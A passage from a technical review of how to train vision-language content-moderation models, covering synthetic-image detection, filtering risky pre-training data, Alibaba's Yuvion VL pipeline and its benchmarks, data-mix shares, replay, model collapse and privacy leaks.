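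*Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection* (2026) offers another account. Many generators work on a compressed form of the image and then decode it into pixels, which leaves faint artefacts. The paper argues that detectors built on large encoders rely on these artefacts. A sensitive encoder might register them without having seen a synthetic image in training. However, one of Zhou and colleagues' tests provides some evidence against this account. They ran real photographs through the compression and decoding steps of three generators, which should leave the same artefacts, but the detector based on DINOv3 flagged at most 7.9% of the photographs. The two accounts could both be partly right, since a classifier may need the artefacts together with a generated scene. Training one encoder twice, with and without synthetic images, would distinguish between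 the two accounts. Zhou and colleagues considered this infeasible for the largest encoders, but Hammoud and colleagues' budget would be enough for a small one.

### Filtering risky images or labelling them

Most developers filter violent, sexual and hateful images out of pre-training data. This limits the harmful content a model can learn to imitate and spares the people who inspect the data from seeing it. The objection is that a model needs some experience of harmful images to recognise them. LLaVA-7B could name most of the unsafe concepts in the test by Qu, Backes and Zhang before any safety training, so its components had already learned them. Thorough filtering might prevent this learning, and fine-tuning would then have to teach a model both what a symbol is and how to judge it.

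Including risky images in pre-training only helps if their captions are accurate. With the CLIP loss, the encoder learns to associate an image with whatever its caption contains, even if the image shows an assault and the caption is a joke. A useful caption would name the act and, where it matters, the context that distinguishes a news photograph from a threat. Writing such captions for a large collection is expensive, and models often refuse to do it, as GPT-4V did for Qu's team.

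Most countries make it a crime to possess sexual images of children, and some extend the ban to generated ones. A developer generally may not keep such material even to train a model to detect it. Image collections gathered from the web can contain it without anyone noticing. Hammoud and colleagues give this as one reason to generate training images from a controlled list of concepts. A language model flagged 3.15% of their list as unsuitable, and a developer could delete those entries before generating any images.

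Yousaf and colleagues seem to overstate the difficulty of filtering when they call it computationally infeasible for a collection as large as LAION-5B. Checking an image takes one forward pass, about a third of the compute of a training update. With a classifier the size of the encoder, checking 5.85 billion images would therefore take as much compute as training on about 2 billion, or 5% of the 40 billion pairs processed in training SigLIP 2. A filter built on a 7-billion-parameter safety model would need many times more compute, but a developer could reserve it for images that the small classifier cannot label confidently.

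Accuracy is the bigger difficulty. Kanjula, Guthikonda and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Toxicity in Image-Text Pretraining Datasets*, filtered the 558,000 pairs used to align LLaVA's projector. LlavaGuard, a safety model, flagged 7,600 images, and a language model that reviewed its reasons confirmed 7,111. A text classifier flagged 892 captions. Just over half of those captions belonged to images already marked for removal, so the researchers removed 7,531 pairs in total, or 1.3%. They did not have people check the removals. They also did not retrain LLaVA on the cleaned data, so the study does not show how filtering affects the model.

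The closest controlled experiment tested image generators. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same generator on several versions of a dataset of about 8 million synthetic images, changing nothing else. LlavaGuard had flagged 1.2% of the images as unsafe. They then gave each generator 9,000 prompts designed to elicit harmful images and 1,000 harmless prompts. Removing the flagged images from the training data lowered the share of unsafe outputs from 20.6% to 16.6%. A stricter filter, which removed every image flagged by at least one of four classifiers, lowered it to 13.6%. On the harmless prompts, about 1% of outputs were unsafe with or without filtering.

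Filtering had no measurable effect on image quality or on how well the images matched their prompts. This is encouraging for developers of image generators, but the quality measures don't test whether a model can identify harm, so they don't answer the objection about recognition. The remaining unsafe outputs suggest that a generator can combine harmless parts into a harmful scene. A vision-language model might likewise recognise some harmful scenes it has never seen, although judging images is a different skill from generating them.

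*Safety Pretraining* (2025), a text-only project, suggests a compromise. The researchers had GPT-4 and a smaller model score web text on five levels of risk, then used the scores to train a filter. Instead of just deleting the harmful text, they had it rewritten to explain the harm, so as to keep historical and scientific facts that a plain filter would remove. This is at best indirect evidence for images, because a new caption doesn't change a violent photograph the way rewriting changes a passage, and the encoder still learns from the original image. The idea does carry over to images that a company does not want to store, since it could delete them and keep written descriptions for the language model.

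Until someone compares filtered and labelled data in the same vision-language model, developers of moderation tools have reason to filter out some risky images but not all. They lose little by removing illegal images and those with misleading captions, but if they also remove every accurately described image of a weapon, wound or extremist symbol, they may lose the most useful data for training a moderation model.

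### Comparing early and late exposure

Adversarial pre-training beat later fine-tuning in Double Visual Defense, but the encoders also differed in size, data and compute, so timing may not explain the result. Any comparison between a company's pre-trained model and a fine-tuned open one would have the same problem. To test whether early exposure itself helps, a researcher would have to train copies of one model on the same images, the same number of times, at different stages.

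Such an experiment could train a small CLIP model on 320 million images, counting repeats, about a quarter as many as Hammoud and colleagues' largest model processed. Of these, 6.4 million would come from showing 200,000 synthetic and risky images with accurate captions 32 times each. The rest would be ordinary image-caption pairs.

| Version | When the labelled images appear | Share of the data at that point |
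|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Spread over the first 90% of training | 2.2% |
| Continued pre-training | Spread over the last 10% | 20% |
| Fine-tuning | Alone, in the last 2% | 100% |
| Control | Never, with ordinary pairs in their place | 0% |

The learning-rate schedule and the timing of the tests could both distort the result. Trainers usually lower the learning rate as training proceeds, so a late image changes the model less than an early one. The researcher should keep the rate constant or repeat the experiment with a different schedule. A model also tends to do best on what it saw last, which would favour fine-tuning in an immediate test. All four versions should therefore go through the same further training on ordinary images, with tests before and after. The later tests matter because further training can undo an earlier choice about data, even when the new data is harmless. When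 Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered generator on a small set of entirely safe photographs, its share of unsafe outputs rose by 8.7 points.

The tests should use matched pairs that differ only in the unsafe feature, images from generators not used in training, and ordinary photographs to measure any loss of performance on them. A linear classifier on each encoder's vectors would show what the encoder had learned, and attaching the same language model to each version would show whether a chatbot could use that information. Training the four versions again with captions that leave out the images' origin and harm would separate the effect of the images from that of the labels.

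If fine-tuning matched pre-training on held-out generators, and still matched it after the further training, few developers would have a reason to include labelled images in pre-training. If the pre-training version kept an advantage that the fine-tuned version lost, companies that train their own encoders should include labelled images from the start, and everyone else should choose an encoder that was trained that way.

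## A pipeline that combines the methods: Yuvion VL

A company that builds a moderation model can add risky images at several stages of training, instead of choosing between early and late exposure. *Yuvion VL* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Alibaba did this with Qwen3-VL. Alibaba trained models of 8 and 32 billion parameters to judge content on social networks and shopping sites. Each size has an instruct version, which answers directly, and a reasoning version, which writes out its reasoning first.

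### Disguised content as adversarial data

The training data combines ordinary images and questions, material on risky concepts, moderation cases from Alibaba's platforms, written reasoning and plain text. The paper does not give the amount of each. The material on risky concepts pairs a flag, logo or protected animal with its meaning and the rules that apply to it. Some of the text comes from the text-only companion series described in *Yuvion LLM* (2026).

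The adversarial part of the data consists of disguises that people use to get past moderators, such as prohibited text in tiny letters, a banned logo with altered colours, a partly covered object, a generated variant of a known image, or a forbidden picture presented as news. This is unrelated to min-max training, which perturbs pixels. When the model fails on a case in testing or in use, the team generates similar images for further training.

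Training on disguises gives no reason to expect protection against computed noise, and the paper reports no test of it.

### Captions first, then verdicts

The first stage continues pre-training on ordinary captions and captions that name risky concepts. The team froze the vision encoder and updated only the projector and the language model. This teaches the language model to name what the encoder already represents, but does not fix the encoder's weaknesses.

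Supervised fine-tuning then trains all the parameters, including the encoder's, on moderation cases. The answers range from a single word to detailed risk categories, explanations that cite evidence, and structured records for other software. The team also varied the wording of the instructions so the model would not depend on one template.

### Confuse-then-Contrast Fine-Tuning

Ordinary fine-tuning shows the model one picture at a time, so it never has to compare a banned emblem with a similar harmless one. Confuse-then-Contrast Fine-Tuning (C2FT) puts such pictures into the same prompt. He, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *C2FT*, a later paper from the same team, give the details. At the end of each pass through the data, the method works as follows:

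1. Find what the model confuses. When it mislabels an image, called the anchor, compare the text vector of its wrong answer with the vectors of the correct answers for the other categories. The closest categories are the likely confusions.
2. Collect hard negatives. For each candidate image from those categories, compute the probability that the model gives to the anchor's label and to the candidate's own label. Keep the image if the two probabilities differ by less than a threshold, set at 0.2.
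3. Collect positives, which are other images with the anchor's label. Choose those whose image and text vectors are closest to the anchor's.
4. Put the anchor and the collected images into one prompt, with the collected images in random order, and train the model to label them all correctly.

The language model can relate any part of one image to any part of another, which helps it find the detail that distinguishes them. Ding and colleagues also trained on several images at once, but the harm in their data came from the combination of images, while each image in Yuvion VL's training has its own label.

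Despite the name, C2FT has no loss that pulls vectors together or pushes them apart. It uses the language model's ordinary loss on groups of images, combined with the same loss on single images:

$$L_{\text{total}} = 0.3\,L_{\text{single}} + 0.7\,L_{\text{group}}.$$

If the average loss is 0.2 on single images and 0.6 on groups, the total is 0.48. Including single images gives the model practice at the task it will perform after training. When He and colleagues trained only on groups in a fixed format, the model learned to list several similar answers so that one of them would be right.

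The rule for hard negatives keeps a candidate image when the model gives similar probabilities to the anchor's label and the image's own label. This works as intended when the probabilities are 0.45 and 0.40. But if they are 0.90 and 0.05, the rule discards the image because the gap is too large, even though the model is confidently wrong. If they are 0.03 and 0.02, the rule keeps the image even though the model gives almost all the probability to other labels. Keeping every image with a high enough probability for the anchor's label would avoid both problems. The positives may also be too easy, because the formula selects the images most similar to the anchor, although He and colleagues describe the positives as varied in appearance.

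### Reasoning training

The reasoning version starts from the model after continued pre-training and apparently skips C2FT. Its first stage is supervised fine-tuning on written reasoning. To produce this reasoning, the team gave other models questions with their correct answers and had them reconstruct the steps between. If two models' conclusions both contradicted the given answer, a person checked the label. If the models' conclusions differed, the team generated new reasoning.

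The next stage is reinforcement learning. The model answers each question five times, and the team keeps the questions on which the model's rewards vary most. The model trains on questions of medium difficulty first and the hardest later. The reward depends on the task and can be based on a correct verdict, a valid output format, and agreement between the reasoning and the final answer. Training on 6% of the data, selected and ordered this way, gave an accuracy of 63.5%, compared with 63.2% for the full data.

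### Gains and losses

The table compares the instruct versions with the Qwen3-VL models they started from. The paper does not specify which version was tested for the last row.

| Average score | Qwen3-VL-8B | Yuvion VL-8B | Qwen3-VL-32B | Yuvion VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and online shopping (12 tests) | 63.7 | 76.1 | 65.7 | 76.9 |
| General ability (23 tests) | 80.2 | 77.8 | 83.6 | 81.0 |
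| Alibaba's in-house tasks (21 tests) | 69.5 | 80.8 | 74.2 | 82.8 |
| Synthetic-image detection (macro F1) | 55.8 | 73.6 | 60.4 | 74.1 |

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for real and synthetic images, and guessing scores about 50 on a balanced set. Qwen3-VL-8B was therefore little better than chance, and training helped a great deal. But GPT-5.4, a general model, scored 75.1. If the test were balanced and the errors split evenly between real and synthetic images, a model scoring 73.6 would wrongly flag 26% of real images. On a platform where 2% of uploads are synthetic, only about 5% of its flags would be correct. The paper does not report whether the test included images from generators held out of training.

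The team set a limit of 3 points on the loss of general ability. The 8B reasoning version exceeded it, falling from 81.7 to 78.1. Losses on some individual benchmarks were larger. The 8B instruct version fell from 67.9 to 58.7 on BLINK, which Qiu and colleagues use to test understanding of several images together. This is odd because the model was trained on groups of images. The 32B instruct version fell from 80.3 to 76.3 on A-Bench, which tests how well models evaluate AI-generated images, so better detection of these images did not bring better understanding of them.

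### Two tests without harmless images

Yuvion VL-32B scored 100 on MM-SafetyBench, compared with 74.7 for Qwen3-VL-32B. A program that calls everything unsafe would also score 100, because every test item counts as unsafe. *MM-SafetyBench* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) pairs each of 1,680 questions that a model should not answer with three images, for 5,040 pairs, and measures how often a model gives a harmful answer. Alibaba's team instead had the model classify pairs as safe or unsafe, after training it on about 4,000 of them and keeping the other questions for the test.

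General models scored between 57 and 64, but this may reflect a different definition of "unsafe". Only eight of the test's 13 scenarios are clearly harmful, such as fraud and hate speech, and they contain 58% of the pairs. The other five concern politics or ask for legal, financial or health advice. A model that flagged all the pairs in the eight clearly harmful scenarios and no others would score about 58. *Eyes Closed, Safety On* (2024) used only eight scenarios because even text-only models did poorly on the rest.

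HOD, a set of pictures of harmful objects, has the same flaw. Ha, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *A Benchmark Dataset for Harmful Object Detection*, collected all 10,631 images by searching for alcohol, insulting gestures, blood, cigarettes, guns and knives. The images they call normal are those in which the object is easy to spot. Yuvion VL-32B trained on about 9,400 of the pictures and scored 98.9 on the rest, up from 46.8. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 14.4, but the prompt did not define "unsafe", and few people would call a glass of wine unsafe.

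These two tests account for more than half of the improvement in the safety average. Without them, the 32B instruct version gains 5.6 points over Qwen3-VL instead of 11.2. Its average is then 72.3, behind Qwen3.5-Plus (76.1), Opus 4.6 (76.0) and GPT-5.4 (74.7), mainly because those models are much better at recognising logos. On only the six remaining public safety tests, Yuvion VL averages 74.2, ahead of the best of those models, Qwen3.5-Plus, at 70.4.

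The 32B instruct version improved from 81.4 to 89.5 on UnsafeBench, which includes safe images, so the model has learned more than to flag everything. But the paper gives no false-alarm rate for harmless pictures that resemble risky ones. *SingGuard* (2026), a paper from Ant Group, includes many such pictures in its test, where about 68% of the image and image-text examples are sensitive but harmless.

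### Familiar tests and changed rules

For at least five of the eight public safety tests, the team trained on one part of the test's collection and tested on another. This split prevents the model from memorising the test answers, but it does not show how well the model handles images from other sources. Results on ProGuard, a test of multimodal safety judgments, suggest that it does much worse on such images. The 32B reasoning version scored 95.4 after the team had set aside 90% of the ProGuard collection for training. In an ablation, a reasoning version scored 77.9, slightly below the two Qwen3-VL reasoning models, which scored 80.1 and 80.6. This version probably scored lower than the 32B one because it had not trained on ProGuard, although the two experiments may differ in other ways.

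The 32B instruct version fell from 84.7 to 67.5 on ProGuard, while the other three Yuvion models scored 94 or more. The paper does not explain the drop. The answer format may have caused it, because models must answer ProGuard's prompt with "Yes" or "No" and most of the other prompts with "safe" or "unsafe". A good average score can hide a failure like this in the model a company deploys.

The in-house tests, like much of the training data, come from Alibaba's moderation records and expert labels. They show what the model can do for Alibaba but provide little evidence of how it would perform on other platforms. One useful test changes the moderation rules in the prompt and checks whether the model applies the new ones.

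| Accuracy under changed rules, 32B | Qwen3-VL, instruct | Yuvion VL, instruct | Qwen3-VL, reasoning | Yuvion VL, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images and text, Chinese | 58.6 | 48.3 | 56.0 | 62.5 |
| Images and text, English | 57.6 | 54.9 | 56.0 | 65.2 |
| Text only, Chinese | 77.6 | 87.7 | 69.4 | 90.8 |
| Text only, English | 70.8 | 86.6 | 80.1 | 86.3 |

The instruct version became worse at applying changed rules to images, perhaps because it had learned the old rules too well. The reasoning version improved on every row, so a platform that often revises its policy should probably choose the reasoning version. The in-house average also leaves out two tests, and the 32B instruct version got worse on both. Its score for reading text in images fell from 58.2 to 54.9, which matters because the model is meant to catch prohibited text in tiny letters.

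### How far the ablations separate the stages

The Yuvion ablation of C2FT does not use safety images or a Yuvion model. Its figures match those that He and colleagues report for Qwen3-VL-4B on landmark photographs and on GQA, a test of questions about everyday scenes. They also report the result for ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which the ablation lacks.

| Training of Qwen3-VL-4B | Landmarks (%) | GQA (%) |
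|---|---|---|
| Ordinary supervised fine-tuning | 82.31 | 65.74 |
| Groups of randomly chosen images | 81.26 | 65.07 |
| Groups of confusable images, without shuffling or single images | 72.64 | 51.42 |
| Complete C2FT | 84.72 | 70.16 |

The gain came from choosing images that the model confuses. Showing it several images at once was not enough, since random groups did slightly worse than single images. The gain also depended on the shuffling and the single images. The researchers trained each model until it stopped improving, without equalising compute, so part of the gain may come from C2FT processing more images. C2FT may well help with banned emblems, which resemble harmless ones much as landmarks resemble each other, but nobody has measured this.

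Adding reinforcement learning to the fine-tuned reasoning model raised the safety average from 84.2 to 85.6 and the general average from 65.3 to 65.9. In another reinforcement learning experiment, the team trained on public safety data and tested on collections from other sources. The score rose from 77.9 to 82.1 on ProGuard, from 48.2 to 67.1 on MLLMGuard and from 48.7 to 59.5 on MMSafetyAware. MMSafetyAware appears to be the test in *Can't See the Forest for the Trees* (2025), part of which checks whether a model is oversensitive. These three gains are the paper's best evidence that the training carries over to unfamiliar tests, but the in-house average did not improve (72.8 before, 72.6 after).

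No ablation removes continued pre-training or the disguised content, or keeps the encoder frozen throughout. Ordinary fine-tuning of Qwen3-VL on the same moderation cases might therefore have achieved most of the gain. The two 32B versions provide slight evidence for this. Their safety averages are 76.9 and 76.7, even though they were trained differently after continued pre-training and apparently only one went through C2FT.

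### Comparable systems

No outside group appears to have published a test of Yuvion VL as of early December 2026. When the paper came out in June, Alibaba was still assessing the risks of releasing the models and offered early access on request.

Two comparable systems focus on handling rules that change, which is the weak point of Yuvion VL's instruct versions. SingGuard receives the current policy with every image and can check the image against each rule. Its developers trained it on the same content under different policies, with the correct label adjusted to each policy. For example, an unsafe image becomes safe when the new policy makes an exception for it. On its developers' own test of 2,000 examples with changed rules, SingGuard reached 74.2% accuracy, compared with 64.7% for Qwen3-VL-8B.

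*Towards Policy Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) introduces SafeGuard-VL, which uses reinforcement learning to reward verdicts that follow the given policy. The paper also includes a test that would suit Yuvion VL. As in SafetyPairs, an image editor makes a safe version of each unsafe picture, but people label both versions under five policies. A model that has memorised one policy would therefore fail when the policy changes.

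## How much synthetic and risky data to mix in

The Yuvion VL paper does not report the share of each kind of training data, so a developer building a similar model has to choose it. They also have to decide whether synthetic and risky images should replace ordinary ones or add to them, whether to train on all the data together or in sequence, and how much ordinary data to keep using so that the model does not forget what it has learned. Most experiments on these choices used image classifiers or image generators, so they are more useful for deciding what to test than for choosing percentages.

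### What the share controls

Suppose a developer has 10,000 risky images and wants them to fill 10% of one million training draws, where one draw means showing the model one image once. The risky images then get 100,000 draws, so each appears ten times. At a share of 1% each would appear once, and at 30% thirty times. In general,

$$\text{share} \times \text{draws} = \text{images} \times \text{repeats},$$

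so nobody can change the share alone. With a fixed collection, a larger share means more repetition, and a model that sees the same image thirty times may memorise it without learning what makes it risky. If 30% does worse than 10% in a test, the collection may simply be too small.

One type of data's share of the images can also differ greatly from its share of the loss, because a chatbot's loss is computed on text tokens. If 10% of the images are risky and have 200-token explanations, while the rest have 20-token answers, the risky images account for 53% of the tokens in the loss.

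A classifier also learns how common each label is in its training data. Suppose a well-calibrated model, trained on equal numbers of real and synthetic images, gives an upload a 90% probability of being synthetic, or odds of 9 to 1. On a platform where 2% of uploads are synthetic, the correct odds are $9 \times 0.02/0.98$, or about 0.18 to 1, which is a probability of 16%. The developer can make this correction after training, so the training mix does not have to match the platform's proportions.

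Every label should include both real and synthetic images. Paxton, Akagić and colleagues (2026), in *Data Safety*, trained classifiers on synthetic copies of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, then replaced only the frogs with photographs. On real test images, recall for frogs rose by 66 to 92 points, but precision fell by 42 to 69 points. The classifiers had apparently learned to label anything that looks like a photograph as a frog. A mix in which every risky image is synthetic, as in ViSU, could lead a model to make the same mistake.

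### Adding or replacing

Adding synthetic images helps most when photographs are scarce and the generator has learned the subject well. In *When T2I Synthetic Data Backfires*, Li, Kuang and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier, ResNet-18, on 100 photographs for each of 100 ImageNet classes. Adding 400 synthetic images per class raised its accuracy from 46.5% to 62.7%. In *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) used the same proportions for chest X-rays, adding 4,000 synthetic images to 1,000 real ones, and found no consistent improvement. The ImageNet generator had learned from a huge web collection, so its images brought in outside knowledge. The X-ray generator had been trained on chest X-rays and probably added little new information.

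Replacing photographs with synthetic images is riskier than adding synthetic images to them. In the search experiments by Xu and colleagues, the bias towards synthetic images grew with their share of the training data. When photographs are plentiful, adding synthetic images does little harm or good, as Fan and colleagues found with 371 million captions.

### Mixing throughout or training in sequence

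Wachter, Niehaus and Schöning (2025), in *Development of Hybrid Artificial Intelligence Training on Real and Synthetic Data*, compared two ways of training image classifiers on real and synthetic images. The first, simple mixing, shuffles the two kinds together. The second trains on the synthetic images until accuracy on real validation images stops improving, then fine-tunes on the real ones. They used three pairs of datasets: CIFAR-10 with copies from Stable Diffusion, photographs of LEGO bricks with computer renderings, and everyday photographs with quick hand drawings. They varied the synthetic share from 10% to 90% in steps of ten points, kept the total number of images the same, and tested only on real images.

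Training in sequence did better in 635 of 810 comparisons, and in 69 of 81 after averaging over ten repetitions. Its advantage usually grew with the share of synthetic data. For a vision transformer (the type of network that most current encoders use) on CIFAR-10, training in sequence was barely more accurate at 10% synthetic data and about twice as accurate at 90%. More real data always helped under both methods, and the first 10% helped most.

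The accuracies at the two extremes, with only real or only synthetic training images, put these results in perspective.

| Network | CIFAR-10, real (%) | CIFAR-10, synthetic (%) | LEGO, real (%) | LEGO, synthetic (%) | Everyday objects, real (%) | Everyday objects, drawn (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 50.9 | 13.3 | 67.0 | 14.2 | 20.6 | 2.4 |
| Convolutional network | 64.1 | 14.3 | 55.8 | 1.3 | 28.7 | 3.5 |
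| Vision transformer | 51.7 | 12.6 | 63.0 | 1.3 | 26.6 | 3.5 |
| Guessing | 10.0 | 10.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

In most cases, networks trained on the synthetic images alone did barely better than chance. The sequence may therefore have won mainly because its second stage removed the poor data. The study included no run on the same few real images alone, so it cannot show whether the synthetic images helped at all. In one clear exception, the convolutional network did better with simple mixing on the hand drawings, perhaps because starting with black lines on white fixed its first layers on crude edges.

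Paxton and colleagues started from networks already trained on ImageNet, which is closer to what most developers do. They also used Stable Diffusion's copies of CIFAR-10. Mixing in 10% real images helped a lot, and with 30% to 40% the results were about as good as with real images alone. In a separate test, they trained on synthetic images and then fine-tuned on 10% real data. Fine-tuning raised the vision transformer's average F1 from 0.698 to 0.901, compared with 0.945 when it was trained on real data. MobileNetV2, a smaller network, rose from 0.444 to 0.695, compared with 0.807. Most of the gain came in the first ten passes, and 140 more added little. Images from another generator, EDM, trained the classifiers nearly as well as photographs did, so the share of real images a developer needs depends heavily on the generator.

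Neither study trained a vision-language model, and both tested only on real images, which favours a method that finishes training on real images. Finishing that way makes sense when synthetic images are used only to make up for a shortage of photographs. When the model has to keep recognising synthetic or risky content, a last stage of ordinary photographs could erase what it has just learned, so mixing the data throughout training is the safer default.

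### Replay against forgetting

A model that trains only on new images can lose old skills, because nothing in the loss penalises the loss of them. Replay puts them back into the loss by mixing in ordinary data. With a replay share $r$, the trainer minimises

$$(1-r)\,L_{\text{new}} + r\,L_{\text{ordinary}}.$$

The best share of replayed data depends on how much the new data differs from the old. In the safety training by Ding and colleagues, 11% was enough to avoid a loss of general ability. The replayed data also has to cover the skills at risk. Captions of everyday scenes will do little to preserve the ability to read small print or follow long instructions.

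Developers of open models often can't replay the original training data because nobody has released it. OpenAI never published CLIP's training set, for example. Developers can use an open dataset instead. For a chatbot, they can also have the original model answer ordinary questions and train the new model on those answers. This takes little compute and keeps the new model close to the original, but errors can build up if each new version is trained on the previous version's answers.

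### Model collapse

Model collapse is the loss of variety when models train repeatedly on the output of earlier models. Suppose 1% of real images show a rare symbol, and a generator learns from a sample of 100. The probability that the sample doesn't contain the symbol is $0.99^{100}$, or 37%. In that case, the generator never draws the symbol, and neither does any later generator that learns only from the first one's images. If every round includes fresh real images, the symbol has a new chance to appear in the training data each time.

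Keeping the old data can also stop the error from growing without limit. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) analyses a series of linear models, each trained on data from its predecessors. The error grows in proportion to the number of rounds if each round's synthetic data replaces the earlier data, but stays below a fixed limit if the real and synthetic data accumulate. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a contrary result, in which collapse persists even in mixed data. Part of the disagreement is over what counts as collapse. The linear analysis uses the term only for unlimited growth in error, so a model that stays permanently worse than one trained on real data does not count. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists work on language models that found a limit to the safe share of synthetic data, though the limit depends on the task.

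A developer runs such a loop when its model writes captions, labels or answers to train its successor, but not when the developer adds pictures from someone else's generator just once.

### Collapse in models that read images

Real images do not prevent collapse if the text is synthetic. He, Xiang and colleagues trained R2GenGPT, a vision-language model, to write reports on 9,781 real chest X-rays. Each new generation was trained on the same X-rays, paired with reports written by the previous generation. After four generations, the vocabulary had shrunk from 8,186 words to 94, and fewer than 1% of the reports were unique. The rate of false reassurance, meaning reports of "no acute findings" despite a critical abnormality, rose from 13.3% to 40.3%. If a moderation model labels real uploads to train its successor, later models could similarly drift towards labelling everything harmless.

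Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2025), in *Multi-modal Synthetic Data Training and Model Collapse*, saw a different pattern in BLIP-2, an older captioning model. They trained it for ten generations on its own captions of 1,000 COCO photographs. Its vocabulary grew, and for the first few generations its captions fitted the images better. Later captions became ungrammatical, and by the tenth generation they scored only 0.017 on BLEU-4, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how many word sequences they share with human captions. Measuring vocabulary alone would not have revealed this failure, so a developer should track performance on real test data with human labels instead.

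Adding captions from MiniCPM, a second model that was not trained in the loop, slowed the decline and raised the final score to 0.071. When BLIP-2 and an image generator both trained on each other's output, the final score fell to 0.009. Hu and colleagues take this as evidence for keeping at least one model fixed as an anchor. They did not test mixing in human captions, and the medical researchers did not test mixing real data into their vision-language model's training, so the right share of real data for this kind of loop is unknown.

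### The medical study at 25%, 50% and 75% real data

He, Xiang and colleagues did test mixing on two other models, one that writes radiology reports without using images and one that generates chest X-rays. The report model was GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Each generation started again from the original GPT-2 and trained on 5,000 reports, some real and some written by the previous generation. The table gives the results after four generations. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts real reports, and was about 5.4 before the loop began. The age error is the average number of years the generated patients' ages would have to shift to match the real distribution.

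| Real data in each round | Perplexity on real reports | Age error in X-rays (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 211.5 | 10.30 |
| 25% | 8.19 | 10.46 |
| 50% | 6.81 | 8.63 |
| 75% | 6.21 | 7.64 |

Mixing in 25% real data brought nearly all of the benefit for predicting real text, but none for the ages. The researchers conclude that 50% to 75% real data may be necessary, which is reasonable for their image generator but less clearly so for the text. They also didn't train a model on the real portion alone. Every generation restarted from GPT-2, so the 1,250 real reports in the 25% mix might have done as well without the synthetic ones.

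Adding more synthetic data did not make up for a lack of real data. With no real reports, increasing the synthetic ones to 25,000 by the fourth generation raised perplexity to 346.6. Choosing better synthetic data helped somewhat. The researchers kept the 75% of synthetic reports closest to the real ones, along with the most unusual real reports. At a real share of 25%, this raised the vocabulary of the output from 43 words to 93. Both figures are tiny, and the model trained without real data used 62 words, more than the unfiltered mix. So a model can recover its ability to predict real text and still produce text with little variety.

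### The limits of standard training

Amin, Bie and colleagues (2026) proved in *Learning from Synthetic Data* that standard training, which picks the model with the fewest errors on all the data so far, can still fail when correct data is mixed in. In their setting, the examples are real, but the previous model supplies a share α of the new labels, and nobody knows which ones.

The proof uses a classification problem with one rare case, which appears on average once in each round's $n$ examples. For large $n$, the first round has about a 37% chance of missing this case, and the model may then label it wrongly. In later rounds, the model's wrong labels for the case are mixed with correct ones, and standard training follows the majority. If α is above one half, the wrong labels arrive faster, and with probability $2\alpha - 1$, or 20% when α is 0.6, they always outnumber the correct ones from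 the start.

With 1,000 examples per round and α at 0.6, the proof implies a lasting error of at least 0.0025%. This minimum is small, but the error falls on rare cases, which matter a great deal in moderation. The result is a worst case, not a forecast, and the threshold of one half does not establish a safe share for a vision-language model.

Other algorithms can learn correctly at any α below 1. One of them treats a label that contradicts the previous model's prediction as correct, because the label can't have come from that model. This fails if people also make mistakes, as they do with risky images. Recording which labels came from a model is easier, and it lets the trainer give those labels less weight or have people check them.

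### How the share of unsafe images affects image generators

In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich and colleagues also raised the share of unsafe training images above the original 1.2%. The rate of unsafe outputs was 16.6% after filtering, 20.6% at the original share, 25.5% at a 5% share and 26.4% at 9.6%, so most of the increase had occurred by 5%.

To separate the effect of the unsafe share from that of the number of unsafe images, the researchers put the same 96,000 unsafe images into a set of 8 million and a set of 1 million. The model trained on the smaller set, where the unsafe share was eight times as high, produced 26.2% unsafe outputs, compared with 20.6% for the other model. But every model trained on 25.6 million draws, so each unsafe image also appeared about 26 times instead of three. The researchers therefore trained another model at an unsafe share of 0.6% for twice as long. Its unsafe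 outputs barely changed, from 18.4% to 18.8%, which suggests that the share matters more than the total number of exposures. However, they did not test an eightfold increase in exposure, which is how much it differed between the first two models.

The effect also varied by type of harm. Weapons made up 37.5% of the unsafe images in the original data but accounted for only 0.8 of the 4.1 points those images added. Nudity made up 27.9% and accounted for 1.8 points.

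These results measure how often a model produces harmful content, so they may not carry over to a moderation model, which has to recognise it. In language models, the two tasks can require opposite choices of training data. According to the survey *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023), Longpre and colleagues found that filtering out toxic text made models less likely to write it but also worse at identifying it.

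*Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (2025) describes an attempt to teach a model to understand harmful text without learning to generate it. Toxic Reddit posts made up about 5% of the 4 billion tokens used for continued pre-training. The method avoids rewarding the model for predicting the toxic words, but keeps them in the context while the model learns to predict what follows. Vision-language models that answer only in text already treat images this way, because the loss covers only text tokens. Training on a violent photograph with a sober caption therefore teaches the model to describe violence without teaching it to generate violent images.

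### Privacy

Developers sometimes use synthetic images to avoid training on private photographs. Li and colleagues found that this can make the photographs still in the training data easier to identify. They measured how well an outsider could tell whether a classifier had trained on a given photograph. On 100 ImageNet classes, they set the test to wrongly flag one in a thousand photographs that weren't in the training data. It correctly identified 12.0% of the training photographs when the classifier had trained on those alone, and 21.2% when it had also trained on four synthetic images per photograph.

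This happens because the photographs become an unusual minority. The synthetic images resemble each other, so the classifier learns their common features easily but has to memorise the photographs one by one. The leak generally grew with the distance between the CLIP vectors of the real and synthetic images. Mixing sometimes reduced the leak when the synthetic images came from a fine-tuned version of Flux-mini, whose images lay closest to the photographs. Increasing the number of synthetic images per photograph from two to six raised accuracy from 86% to 90% but made the photographs slightly easier to identify.

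Li and colleagues also compared each mixed model with one that reached the same accuracy by training on extra photographs, and found that the mixed model leaked more. That comparison matters only to a developer who could get more photographs. All the classifiers fitted their training images almost perfectly, which makes memorisation likely. A large model that sees each image once should leak less, but a small set of user uploads or evidence photographs repeated ten or thirty times in the mix is still at risk.

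### Choosing a mix

Since no published percentage fits every model, a developer has to find one by experiment:

1. Before training, fix the number of draws, the learning-rate schedule and the largest acceptable loss of general ability. Alibaba's limit for Yuvion VL was 3 points.
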